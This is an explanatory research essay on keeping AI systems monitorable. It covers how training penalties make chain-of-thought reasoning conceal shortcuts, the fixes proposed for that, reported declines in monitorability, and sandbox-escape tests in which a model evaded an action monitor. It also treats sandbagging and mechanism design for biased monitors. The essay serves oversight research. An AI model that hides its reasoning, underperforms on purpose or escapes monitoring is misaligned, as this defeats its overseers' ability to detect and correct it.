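Let x be the task, z the reasoning and y the output. The model writes z first and then y, so it produces the pair with probability π(z | x) π(y | x, z). The reward R(y) depends only on the output. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train such models, change the model's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward J fastest:

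$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) \;+\; R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\big].$$

The factor ∇ log π(z | x) is the change in the weights that makes the reasoning z more likely. The first term multiplies it by R(y). The update therefore reinforces whatever reasoning came before a well-paid output, even though no grader ever looked at that reasoning. Averaged over the outputs that may follow it, a piece of reasoning in effect earns

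$$\bar R(z) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,R(y).$$

For the most part this is what the overseer wants, because it is how a model learns to reason usefully. The trouble comes from penalties on how the output looks. Suppose a model gets its answer from a hint. The right answer earns 1, and an output that mentions the hint loses 1. If the reasoning mentions the hint, the output does so too in half of all cases. If the reasoning doesn't, the output mentions it in only 10%. Reasoning that mentions the hint then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, and reasoning that leaves it out earns 0.9. If the model mentions the hint in its reasoning with probability p = σ(w), where w is a single adjustable weight, the gradient is

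$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = p(1-p)(0.5-0.9),$$

which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Training pushes p toward zero, although the grader has read nothing but outputs.

The second route is generalisation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so the second term of the update, which is meant to make outputs look safe, also changes how the model writes everything else. A model that has learned not to mention hints in its answers may stop mentioning them anywhere. This could happen even if the wording of the reasoning did not affect the wording of the output.

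### Three tasks and two repairs

Drori and colleagues tested both routes on open models from the Qwen family and averaged the results over ten runs. In each task, they rewarded success and applied a penalty based on a check of the output. They then ran the same check on the reasoning but did not use the result in training.

In the first task, the model had to submit an answer through a program that checked it. The researchers chose the answers at random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the answer from the checking program. They penalised outputs that mentioned doing so. The model kept submitting correct answers nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned their source less often.

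In the third task, which was similar, the model answered questions whose "correct" answers were chosen at random, and a hint in the question gave the answer away. When the researchers penalised outputs that mentioned the hint, the hint also appeared much less often in the reasoning, but the model still relied on it.

The second task was to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied to outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded form disappeared from the reasoning as well. Its absence doesn't conceal anything, because the unwanted behaviour was writing the expansion. The task shows that a penalty on outputs can change how a model reasons, but only the other two tasks show reasoning that leaves out something the model did.

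The update formula suggests a repair for each route. For the first, which the researchers call conditional spillover, split the reward into the part for the task, T(y), and the penalty, P(y), and let only the first part reinforce the reasoning:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,T(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) \;+\; (T(y)-P(y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\big].$$

In the example with the hint, both kinds of reasoning now receive a reward of 1, so the pressure on p disappears. Drori and colleagues call this reward targeting. For the second route, they use a method they call mind and face, in which one model writes the reasoning and another writes the output, so that training on the output doesn't change the reasoning model's weights. Each method addresses only one route. With two models and the ordinary update, for example, the reasoning model still gets more reward for reasoning that leads to unpenalised outputs.

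Together, the repairs removed the spillover in the first task and restored most of the expanded derivatives in the second, while the training reward stayed high in both. In the hint task, they kept the reasoning as informative as it was in training without a penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero. Each repair alone also preserved the mentions of the hint, and the reward fell less. The paper's abstract reports that both monitorability and performance improved over regular training, which is true of two of the three tasks.

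These tasks resemble the easy shortcut in the table above, since a model hardly needs to write anything down to copy an answer. When *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) first reported the effect, the safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in a comment, and added that a model trained on a single task can pick up habits specific to it. The newer paper adds tasks, which addresses the second objection, but the first still limits how far the result generalizes. Drori and colleagues' results don't contradict earlier findings that models kept their reasoning informative when they could not do the task without it.

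Even a reward without a penalty can have mixed effects on monitoring. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), monitors became much less accurate in two of three environments when the model was rewarded for the task alone. Adding a reward for avoiding alarms made monitoring worse in all three. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined reports of the opposite effect, in which reasoning becomes more informative early in training on problems with checkable answers. It found that this effect depends strongly on the training data, with varied data and practice at following instructions mattering most. Gains in problem-solving didn't reliably come with more transparent reasoning.

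### Paying for informative reasoning

A third choice is to reward the reasoning, but not for its content. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(Z;Y\mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,z)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which compares how predictable the output is with the reasoning and without it. If an output has a probability of 0.5 given the task alone and 0.9 given the reasoning as well, it contributes ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. Reasoning that has no bearing on the output contributes nothing on average. No monitor takes part, so the model has no alarm to avoid.

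Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not become less useful, the extra training made it easier to predict unsafe responses. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* also reports that a reward of this type kept the reasoning monitorable and prevented reward hacking.

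The measure has a gap, though, because reasoning in the hint task that only named the answer would predict the output perfectly without mentioning the hint. The formula also doesn't require that anyone else can follow the text. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons in French for a monitor that can read only English, where the monitor fails even though the text contains all the information. The experiments suggest that the reward still helps in practice, but they don't show what would happen under long training, which is when Baker and colleagues' penalty stopped working.

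### Reasoning as evidence in late 2026

All of these choices assume that the reasoning is worth protecting. A year ago the evidence for that was fairly strong. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could see the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions in practical settings, and that the leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. An overseer could therefore gain some monitorability at the same level of capability by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, though this took more compute.

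In March 2026, OpenAI added a second reason for confidence. Models did surprisingly badly when told to control their written reasoning, which suggested that they would also be bad at hiding things from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with further training and longer reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception, though nobody had noticed. Cheng points out that it had very strong control over its reasoning but came out before the benchmark that measures this control existed.

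By November, OpenAI had revised its view. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two quantities: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. At a perplexity of 10, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers aim to lower perplexity in the first, most expensive stage of training, so this problem comes with ordinary progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading developers to publish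 their figures. OpenAI concedes that both quantities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. In the calculation with the honest worker and the shortcut, this limit determines whether a penalty on reasoning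 can work, because the more a model can do without writing down its working, the closer the silent shortcut comes to the full 90%.

AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models do this unprompted.

*Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI denies that it put any direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. If that is right, reasoning can lose much of its value as evidence even when the overseer does not grade it at all. OpenAI also denies that changes to Astra's architecture were responsible, but this is harder to reconcile with its own November finding that some such changes improve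 a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down.

According to TNW (2026), Pachocki was one of about forty researchers who in July 2025 asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Without the reasoning, the overseer has only the model's actions to judge, and AISI's tests suggest that actions are becoming weaker evidence too. The institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in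 an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

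## Rewards that are recorded only some of the time

The monitor in the sandbox tests watched every run but saw only the actions. Other overseers see everything, but only some of the time. For example, the owner of a household robot complains if it spills water while she is at home. If it spills water while she is out and the floor dries before she returns, she says nothing, although she would have minded just as much.

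Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give a formal model of this situation. The environment produces a reward rᵉ at every step, whether or not anyone records it. A separate process, the *monitor*, determines when the learner sees that reward. The monitor has its own states, such as on and off, which the agent may be able to change. It also has its own reward rᵐ, typically a cost for being watched. At each step the learner receives either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, which means that nothing was recorded. Its goal is to maximise

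$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r^e_t + r^m_t)\Big],$$

which includes the rewards it never saw. The learner does see the states and actions throughout.

### A corridor with a button

In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (2024), Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling use the example of a robot in a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other. The robot starts next to the small coin, and its learning algorithm receives a coin's value only if the robot has pressed a button that turns on a monitor.

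Suppose the small coin is worth 1 and one move away, and the large coin is worth 10 and four moves away. Pressing the button takes one step, and every later step with the monitor on subtracts 1 from the reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and a run ends when the robot takes a coin.

| Behaviour | True return | Return if ⊥ counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Small coin, monitor off | 1 | 0 |
| Large coin, monitor off | 7.29 | 0 |
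| Press the button, then small coin | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button, then large coin | 3.47 | 3.47 |

The best policy takes the large coin and leaves the monitor off. The coin is worth 10 whether or not the monitor is on, so once the learner has learned the coin's value, recording it only adds a penalty. But the robot has to press the button during training so that the learner can observe that value.

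A learner that reads a missing reward as zero chooses the option in the last row. It asks for monitoring on every run and loses 3.82 each time. Penalties make this mistake more serious. In one of Parisi and colleagues' test grids, some cells carried a penalty of 10, and the agent could ask for monitoring, which reduced its reward by 0.2 per step. The learner that counted ⊥ as zero crossed the penalty cells unmonitored, then asked for monitoring when it reached the goal.

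Discarding every step without a recorded reward also failed. That learner learned only about monitored behaviour, so it asked for monitoring at every step. The successful learner kept a table of the average recorded reward for each action in each state of the environment, and used these averages wherever a reward was missing. The table ignores the monitor's state, so a penalty recorded once also counts against the same action when it is unmonitored. This learner found the best policy in all three grids, in each of 100 runs.

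Parisi and colleagues prove that the method works if the agent can keep returning to every combination of states, every reward is visible under some conditions, and the monitor never alters a reward. Some common programming habits violate the last condition. For example, many training programs clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which makes a loop that earns 2 and loses 10 look the same as one that earns 1 and loses 1.

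Getting the robot to press the button is itself difficult. Many learners explore optimistically, assuming that anything untried is excellent until recorded rewards show otherwise. In the corridor, both coins look equally good at first, and the small one is closer. The robot takes the small coin with the monitor off, so the learner records no reward and never revises its estimate of that coin. The robot then has no reason to try the button, which it knows carries a penalty.

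The remedy in the corridor paper separates exploration from reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's states. When the least-tried action falls too far behind, the agent takes the fastest route it has learned to the state where it can try that action, whatever the reward. In tests with several environments and monitors, each repeated 100 times, only this method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every test. Hiding a random half of the nonzero rewards was enough to lead the optimistic learner to poor policies.

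### Rewards that never appear

If the button is broken, no exploration method can reveal what the coins are worth. Parisi and colleagues call two processes indistinguishable if every policy produces the same records with the same probabilities in both. A process is *solvable* if some policy is optimal in every process indistinguishable from it. It is *hopeless* if the records are compatible with any environment rewards, as when the monitor never shows a reward.

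Many cases lie in between. Suppose the learner can see the small coin's value but never the large one's, and knows only that rewards lie between −10 and 10. The robot should take the large coin if it is worth 10 and leave it if it is worth −10, so no policy is right in both cases. But a hidden reward doesn't always matter. If the large coin were 30 moves away, even a value of 10 would shrink to less than 0.5 after discounting, so the small coin would be the better choice whatever the large one was worth.

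For the cases in between, Parisi and colleagues suggest the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{m'}\ J_{m'}(\pi),$$

where m′ ranges over the indistinguishable processes and J is the expected return in each. This policy is *minimax-optimal*. In practice, it treats every reward that can never appear as the lowest possible one. The robot takes the small coin, and if the large one was in fact worth 10, it gives up 6.29 for safety. The learner also has to know how low rewards can go, because without a lower limit there is no worst case to plan for.

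A learner doesn't know at first which rewards are permanently hidden and which are merely hard to see. If it is pessimistic about everything it has not seen, it never looks. If it is optimistic, it keeps looking forever for rewards that cannot appear. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, alternate between two kinds of episode:

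- In an *optimize* episode, the agent follows the best policy under the current estimates. Each estimate of a reward or of how states change gets a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations, so poorly known options look slightly better than the data suggest. A reward that the learner has never recorded gets the lowest possible value instead.
- In an *observe* episode, the agent tries to record rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts, the highest plausible chance of success is 1 − e^(−c/n), where c sets the level of confidence. With c = 3, this is 63% after 3 attempts and 1% after 300, so the agent gradually gives up.

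In the practical version, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so they make up a smaller and smaller share of the total.

The main test was a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several cells with a permanently hidden reward of −10. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure while avoiding the snake and the hidden penalties. It still learned this, but much more slowly, when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was on. Giving the algorithm a correct model of the monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by 30%. An agent using the method from the corridor paper kept walking over the hidden penalties, because it started with random guesses about rewards and nothing ever corrected them. Pessimistic starting guesses would eventually have fixed this. The new algorithm did better on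 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other 5. Kazemipour and colleagues tuned its settings by hand for each environment, which a user facing a new task might not be able to do.

### From the watched half of the room to the other half

These methods keep a table with a separate entry for every state, so the learner can't apply what it learns in one state to another. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the tables with neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar states. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room of 100 cells, a task for which a table would need more than 10²¹ entries. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor.

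In one test, the learner saw rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the formal definition, because plants on the right might not need water. The robot still watered plants correctly on both sides, and the reward network's error was almost the same in both halves (a ratio of 1.004). It succeeded because the plants in the two halves were alike, which the learner had no way to check.

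Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half and gave the robot a reward of −1 for watering one. The learner never observed this penalty, and the robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The ratio of the errors rose above two billion, which exaggerates the change. If the network's predictions stay between −1 and 1, its squared error cannot exceed 4, so most of that ratio comes from an extremely small error on the visible side.

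To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks mostly agreed where they had data but could differ elsewhere. To train the cautious policy, the researchers repeatedly drew ten networks and improved the policy according to the most pessimistic one. In this test, the learner could see cacti on the left, while five unfamiliar kinds of plant grew only on the right. With a single network, the robot watered one of these kinds 4.01 times per episode, while the cautious policy watered it about a fifth as often.

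Most of that drop may come from averaging the networks rather than from caution. In the preprint of the same paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) report a policy that used the average of all ten networks without favouring the pessimistic ones. It watered the unfamiliar plant 1.23 times, compared with 0.75 for the cautious policy. Averaging therefore accounts for about 85% of the reduction, and caution for the rest. Caution also reduced the watering of ordinary plants by about 12%.

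### When feedback is enough

A theory called partial monitoring gives a general test of whether a learner can find the best action from incomplete feedback. It covers single decisions that repeat, with no states in between. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, set it out as follows. Let L_ao be the loss from action a when the hidden outcome is o, and let Φ_ao be the feedback that the learner then sees. For every two actions a and b, there must be a function w with

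$$L_{ao} - L_{bo} = \sum_c w(c,\Phi_{co}) \quad\text{for every outcome } o.$$

In words, the learner must be able to compute the difference in loss between any two actions from the actions' feedback. It doesn't need the losses themselves, just as the delivery overseer didn't need the constant that her evaluator's comparisons didn't determine.

In their first example, a service answers questions with a cheap language model or pays for a strong one, whose answers count as correct. Suppose a wrong answer costs 5:

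| Action | Loss if the cheap answer is right | Loss if it is wrong | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the cheap answer | 0 | 5 | none |
| Pay for the strong answer | 1 | 1 | whether the cheap one was right |

The loss from the cheap answer minus the loss from paying is −1 if the cheap answer is right and 4 if it is wrong. Paying reveals whether the cheap answer is right, so w can assign −1 to the feedback "right", 4 to "wrong", and 0 to the silence after a cheap answer. The condition therefore holds, and the service can learn to pay whenever the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 1/5.

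The second example is a spam filter that can put an email in the inbox, put it in the spam folder, or ask the user. Misplacing an email incurs a loss of 1, asking incurs a loss of c, and only asking produces feedback. The loss for the inbox minus the loss for the spam folder is 1 if the email is spam and −1 if it isn't. The user's answer shows which value applies, so the condition holds again. If the filter cannot ask, the right-hand side of the condition has the same value for spam and for ordinary email, so it cannot equal both 1 and −1, and the game is hopeless.

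How fast the filter learns depends on whether asking is ever the best action. If c is 0.3, asking is best whenever the chance of spam is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the filter gets feedback in exactly the cases where it is unsure, and its regret over T emails grows like √T. If c is 0.6, guessing always has a lower expected loss than asking, so every question adds to the filter's regret, which grows like T^(2/3). These are the same two rates as for an overseer learning what to pay. The corridor resembles the second case, since the best policy never presses the button.

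### Random full checks

An overseer can also operate the monitor herself by inspecting a random share of runs completely. Suppose misconduct gains the agent g on every run, she checks each run with probability q, and a check that finds misconduct costs the agent a penalty F. Misconduct then earns g − qF on average, so it doesn't pay if

$$F > \frac{g}{q}.$$

If the gain is 1 and she checks one run in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 100. The agent must not be able to tell in advance which runs she will check, because otherwise q is zero on the runs she skips and no penalty is large enough.

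For an agent that understands the rule, this is the end of the matter. A learned policy has to discover it from its own rewards, and rare checks make that slow. The table assumes a gain of 1, a penalty of twice the minimum, and a reward of 0 for honest runs. Its last column gives the number of acts of misconduct after which their average loss reaches twice its standard error:

| Share of runs checked | Penalty | Chance that the first 50 acts all go unpunished | Acts needed |
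|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.5% | 144 |
| 1% | 200 | 61% | about 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 95% | about 16,000 |

Each unpunished act of misconduct earns the full gain, so training reinforces misconduct until a penalty arrives. If the policy misbehaves in only one run in 50 and the overseer checks 1% of runs, the first penalty comes after 5,000 runs on average. Larger penalties reduce the figures in the last column by at most a factor of four, as with the courier's bonuses for hidden effort. Clipping can make the penalty too small to deter misconduct. If rewards are limited to the range from −1 to 1 and the overseer checks 1% of runs, misconduct that earns 1 when unchecked still earns 0.98 on average, however large the intended penalty.

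The overseer can avoid part of this by training only on the runs she checked. The gain then also counts only in those runs, so a penalty slightly above 1 is enough, and unpunished acts no longer reinforce the behaviour. Discarding unrecorded steps failed in the grids because the agent could choose when to be monitored, which it cannot do when checks are random. But the learner still waits 100 acts on average for the first evidence. Kazemipour and colleagues show that some such delay is unavoidable. Their bound on the number of steps with a poor policy grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, and they prove for a simpler problem that essentially no algorithm can improve on this dependence.

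### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Between full checks, an overseer usually has a cheaper and less reliable judgement of each run. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between accurate labels and weak ones, where an accurate label cost ten times as much. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, to answer yes-or-no questions about short texts, first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on accurate labels.

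| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget is small, the model learns more from many weak labels than from a few accurate ones. As the budget grows, the model learns most of what it can from weak labels, and accurate ones become the better purchase. The shares are percentages of labels, not of money, so a 90% share of weak labels at a budget of 257 uses roughly half the money, and a 30% share at 1,025 uses about 4%.

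Which cases the overseer labelled accurately made less difference. Choosing those where the model was least certain after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, a gain within the margin of error, and didn't help at a budget of 1,025. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a standard knowledge test with only ten accurate examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepts, though other features of that service may have contributed.

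Balagopalan and colleagues use an algorithm to decide, for each question, whether to run the strong model. The algorithm uses features of the question and the weak model's uncertainty and internal state. It did better than earlier methods in their tests.

Mallen and Belrose's results probably overstate how useful cheap labels would be for setting rewards. Their weak labels were wrong in some cases and right in similar ones, so a capable model could learn the pattern behind them. But an evaluator at the door camera gives every flowerbed run the same label as a path run, so a thousand more such labels would repeat the mistake. Also, no agent in the experiment gained by producing cases that the weak labeller would get wrong. Mallen and Belrose note that they tested only yes-or-no classification, and that their benchmarks were not reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%.

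## A weak monitor that sets the reward of a stronger agent

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses an overseer who lets one AI system set the reward of a more capable one. It uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for participants who have their own aims and know things the rule-maker doesn't. Mallen and Belrose's weak labeller had no stake in the outcome, and the model that learned from it had nothing to hide, but the overseer here can't assume that either condition holds.

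Classic models of delegation assume that the overseer knows how the agent's aims differ from hers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for AI. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the overseer is unsure what the agent wants, what it can do and what it knows. In the examples below, she usually sees the agent's action but not the situation it responds to, unlike in the courier example, where the agent's effort was hidden.

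### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

A strong chess program can lose on purpose, but a weak one can't win on purpose. An agent can likewise fail a test it could have passed, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test beyond its ability. The model builds on this asymmetry:

1. The agent reports its type, meaning its aims, abilities and information. The report may be a statement, a test score or a record from a trial period. An agent can claim to be less capable than it is, but not more.
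2. The overseer responds with a recommended plan and a reward schedule, which attaches a reward to each action. A reward of minus infinity amounts to a ban.
3. The agent sees evidence about the situation and takes the action with the highest sum of its own payoff and the reward.

The revelation principle lets an overseer ignore most of the ways she could combine tests, interviews and trial periods. Whatever result some arrangement produces, she can also get from one in which the agent does best by reporting its type truthfully and following the recommended plan. In the proof, she works out what the reported type would have done under the original arrangement and recommends it. Lying about its type then has the same effect as imitating another type under the original arrangement, which the agent had no reason to do. She still has to rule out combinations of a lie and a later action, such as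 pretending to be weak to get loose rules and then doing something only a strong agent can do.

In one example, an agent controls the heating in a building. Each day it sees how much heat the building needs, a number t equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and chooses a setting a. The overseer wants a = t but never learns t. The agent prefers a = t + b, where b is a positive bias.

If the overseer can only impose an upper limit, the best limit for an agent with a bias b of up to 0.5 is 1 − b. A strong agent with a bias of 0.4 should get a limit of 0.6. A weak agent with a bias of 0.2 would get a limit of 0.8, but it needs none if it can't go above 0.7. If test scores determine the limits, the strong agent will fail the test on purpose to avoid the 0.6 limit. If the biases are swapped, the strong agent's limit is 0.8 and the weak agent's is 0.6, so the strong agent wants to pass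 the test, which the weak agent can't do.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds generally for such limits. If bias falls as ability rises, testing the agent is as good for the overseer as knowing its type. Testing is no better for her than setting a single limit for every agent if bias rises with ability.

### Correcting a known bias

Rewards can do more than limits. Let the agent's own payoff be −(a − t − b)², and add a reward of −2ba. The total is

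$$-(a-t-b)^2-2ba = -(a-t)^2-b^2-2bt.$$

The last two terms don't depend on the setting, so the agent does best by choosing a = t in every state. The overseer has to know b, but not t. With b = 0.3, the reward is −0.6a, and on a day when the building needs 0.5 the agent faces these options:

| Setting | Own payoff | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.39 |
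| 0.6 | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

If the overseer overestimates the bias by e, the agent chooses t − e. If she estimates the bias at 0.2 when it is 0.3, every setting is 0.1 too high. Her loss, the average squared error, is then 0.01, compared with 0.09 without a correction. The correction increases her loss only if her estimate has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true bias.

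When the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, her best single correction uses the average, 0.3, and her loss is 0.04. Her loss would be 0.13 with no correction and 0.083 if she ignored the agent and fixed the setting at 0.5. With the best upper limit, which is about 0.64 by Bergemann and colleagues' formula, her loss would be 0.057.

### What rewards for actions cannot fix

The correction relies on the agent wanting to follow t, so it fails for an agent that prefers the opposite setting, 1 − t. The states 0 and 1 are enough to show this. To get a setting of 0 in state 0, the overseer must make the reward for 0 at least 1 higher than the reward for 1. To get a setting of 1 in state 1, she must do the reverse, and she can't do both. An agent that wants to harm her might have this preference, and the designer in Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) doesn't know whether the AI wants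 to help or hurt. An agent that doesn't care about t is only slightly better, because the overseer can make it indifferent between settings but can't make the right one strictly best.

Bergemann and colleagues' condition for implementable behaviour, nested cyclical monotonicity, extends this check to any number of states. Let a_k be the action that the overseer wants after evidence s_k, and let U(a, s) be the agent's expected own payoff. For every cycle of evidence s₁, …, s_K that returns to s₁, the condition requires

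$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[U(a_k,s_k)-U(a_{k+1},s_k)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

In words, the agent must not gain in total by always taking the action meant for the next piece of evidence in the cycle. If it does gain, no rewards for actions can prevent this, because the rewards cancel around the cycle. For the two states above, the sum is −2 for the contrary agent and 2 for the biased one, whatever its bias.

The condition is "nested" because the overseer must also pass a second test of the same form, with reports in place of evidence. Each report leads to a whole reward schedule, so the second test compares what an agent expects from its own schedule with what it expects from another type's, given the actions it would choose under each.

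The second test shows why she can't simply ask the agent for its bias. Suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.5. Claiming 0.5 brings a reward of −a, while claiming 0.1 brings −0.2a, so she has to offer a fixed bonus for claiming 0.5. An agent with a bias of 0.5 is 0.56 better off claiming 0.1, so the bonus must be at least 0.56. But an agent with a bias of 0.1 loses only 0.24 by claiming 0.5 and would lie for any larger bonus, so no bonus keeps both agents honest. Banning settings outside the range from 0 to 1 changes the two figures only to 0.54 and 0.26.

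### Giving a biased monitor power over the agent

The overseer therefore needs another source for the bias. In Bergemann and colleagues' fifth example, a monitor observes it, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor is weak because it doesn't see t and can't do the work itself. It also has its own bias, w, and wants a = t + w. The overseer can give it one of three powers:

- **Approval:** it either lets the agent act freely or imposes a fixed setting of 0.5.
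- **Permissions:** it chooses which settings the agent may use.
- **Rewards:** it chooses any reward schedule based on the setting.

A monitor that controls the rewards offers −2(b − w)a. The agent then chooses t + w, which is perfect for the monitor and costs the overseer w², whatever the agent's bias. The table gives her loss when w = 0.1 and the agent has a bias of either 0.3 or 0:

| Chance that the agent is biased | Approval | Permissions | Rewards |
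|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 30% | 0.0270 | 0.0209 | 0.0100 |

More power never makes the monitor worse off. It helps the overseer only if the agent is likely enough to be biased, because the monitor also interferes with an unbiased agent. For example, under the second power, the monitor forbids settings below 0.2 even though an unbiased agent would have chosen correctly.

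### A menu with two traps

The overseer can do better by writing a menu of reward schedules and restricting the monitor to it. Each schedule corresponds to a claim b′ about the agent's bias and gives a reward of −2b′a for any setting a between 0 and 1. The menu alone is not enough, because a biased monitor can still misreport the agent's bias. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 that sees an agent with a bias of 0.3 would claim 0.2, and the agent would then choose t + 0.1, the setting the monitor prefers.

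Bergemann and colleagues therefore add two extreme settings to every schedule, for example 1.8 and −0.8, and ban all other settings outside the normal range. The extreme settings pay −2b′a plus a bonus, here (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. The menu then works as follows:

1. Once the schedule has cancelled the claimed bias, the agent acts as if its ideal setting were t + (b − b′).
2. The size of the bonus makes the agent prefer 1.8 to 1 exactly when this ideal is above 1, and −0.8 to 0 exactly when it is below 0.
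3. If the claim is true, the ideal is t, which stays within the normal range, so the agent never uses the extreme settings.
4. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the ideal is t + 0.1. In the tenth of states where t is above 0.9, the agent turns the heating up to 1.8. Overstating the bias leads to −0.8 in the coldest settings' place, when t is near 0.

If the monitor reports the agent's bias truthfully, its loss is 0.01, the square of its own bias. Understating the agent's bias by 0.1 produces the monitor's preferred outcome in 90% of states, but the other 10% raise its average loss to 0.056. Understating by only 0.01 still raises the loss to 0.013. The risk of an extreme setting and the gain from lying both shrink in proportion to the lie, so no lie, however small, reduces the monitor's loss.

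The overseer needs to know only a bound on the size of the monitor's bias, not the bias itself. If the bound is B, the upper extreme must exceed 1 + B + √(B² + 2B), which is about 1.56 when B = 0.1. Bergemann and colleagues prove that being truthful is then the monitor's only best choice, and that the agent chooses a = t except in states of probability zero.

However, the traps increase the overseer's loss when the monitor makes an honest mistake. In the model, the monitor reads the agent's bias exactly. If it instead misreads 0.3 as 0.25, the agent chooses 1.8 in 5% of states, and the overseer loses 0.036. Under the plain correction, without traps, she would lose 0.0025 from the same misreading. Once misreadings exceed about 0.015, she does better to let a monitor with a bias of 0.1 choose any reward. That accuracy is a demanding standard for a monitor that relies on written reasoning, which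 is becoming weaker evidence. The overseer must also permit two extreme actions and reward them with a bonus, which would be reckless if those actions could do irreversible harm.

### Agents that report on each other

In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, the overseer uses one agent's report to check another's. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents receive the signal H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, receives L instead. An agent with H therefore believes there is a 2/3 probability that the other also has H, while an agent with L knows that the other has H. Both agents prefer action 1, but the overseer wants both actions to match the state.

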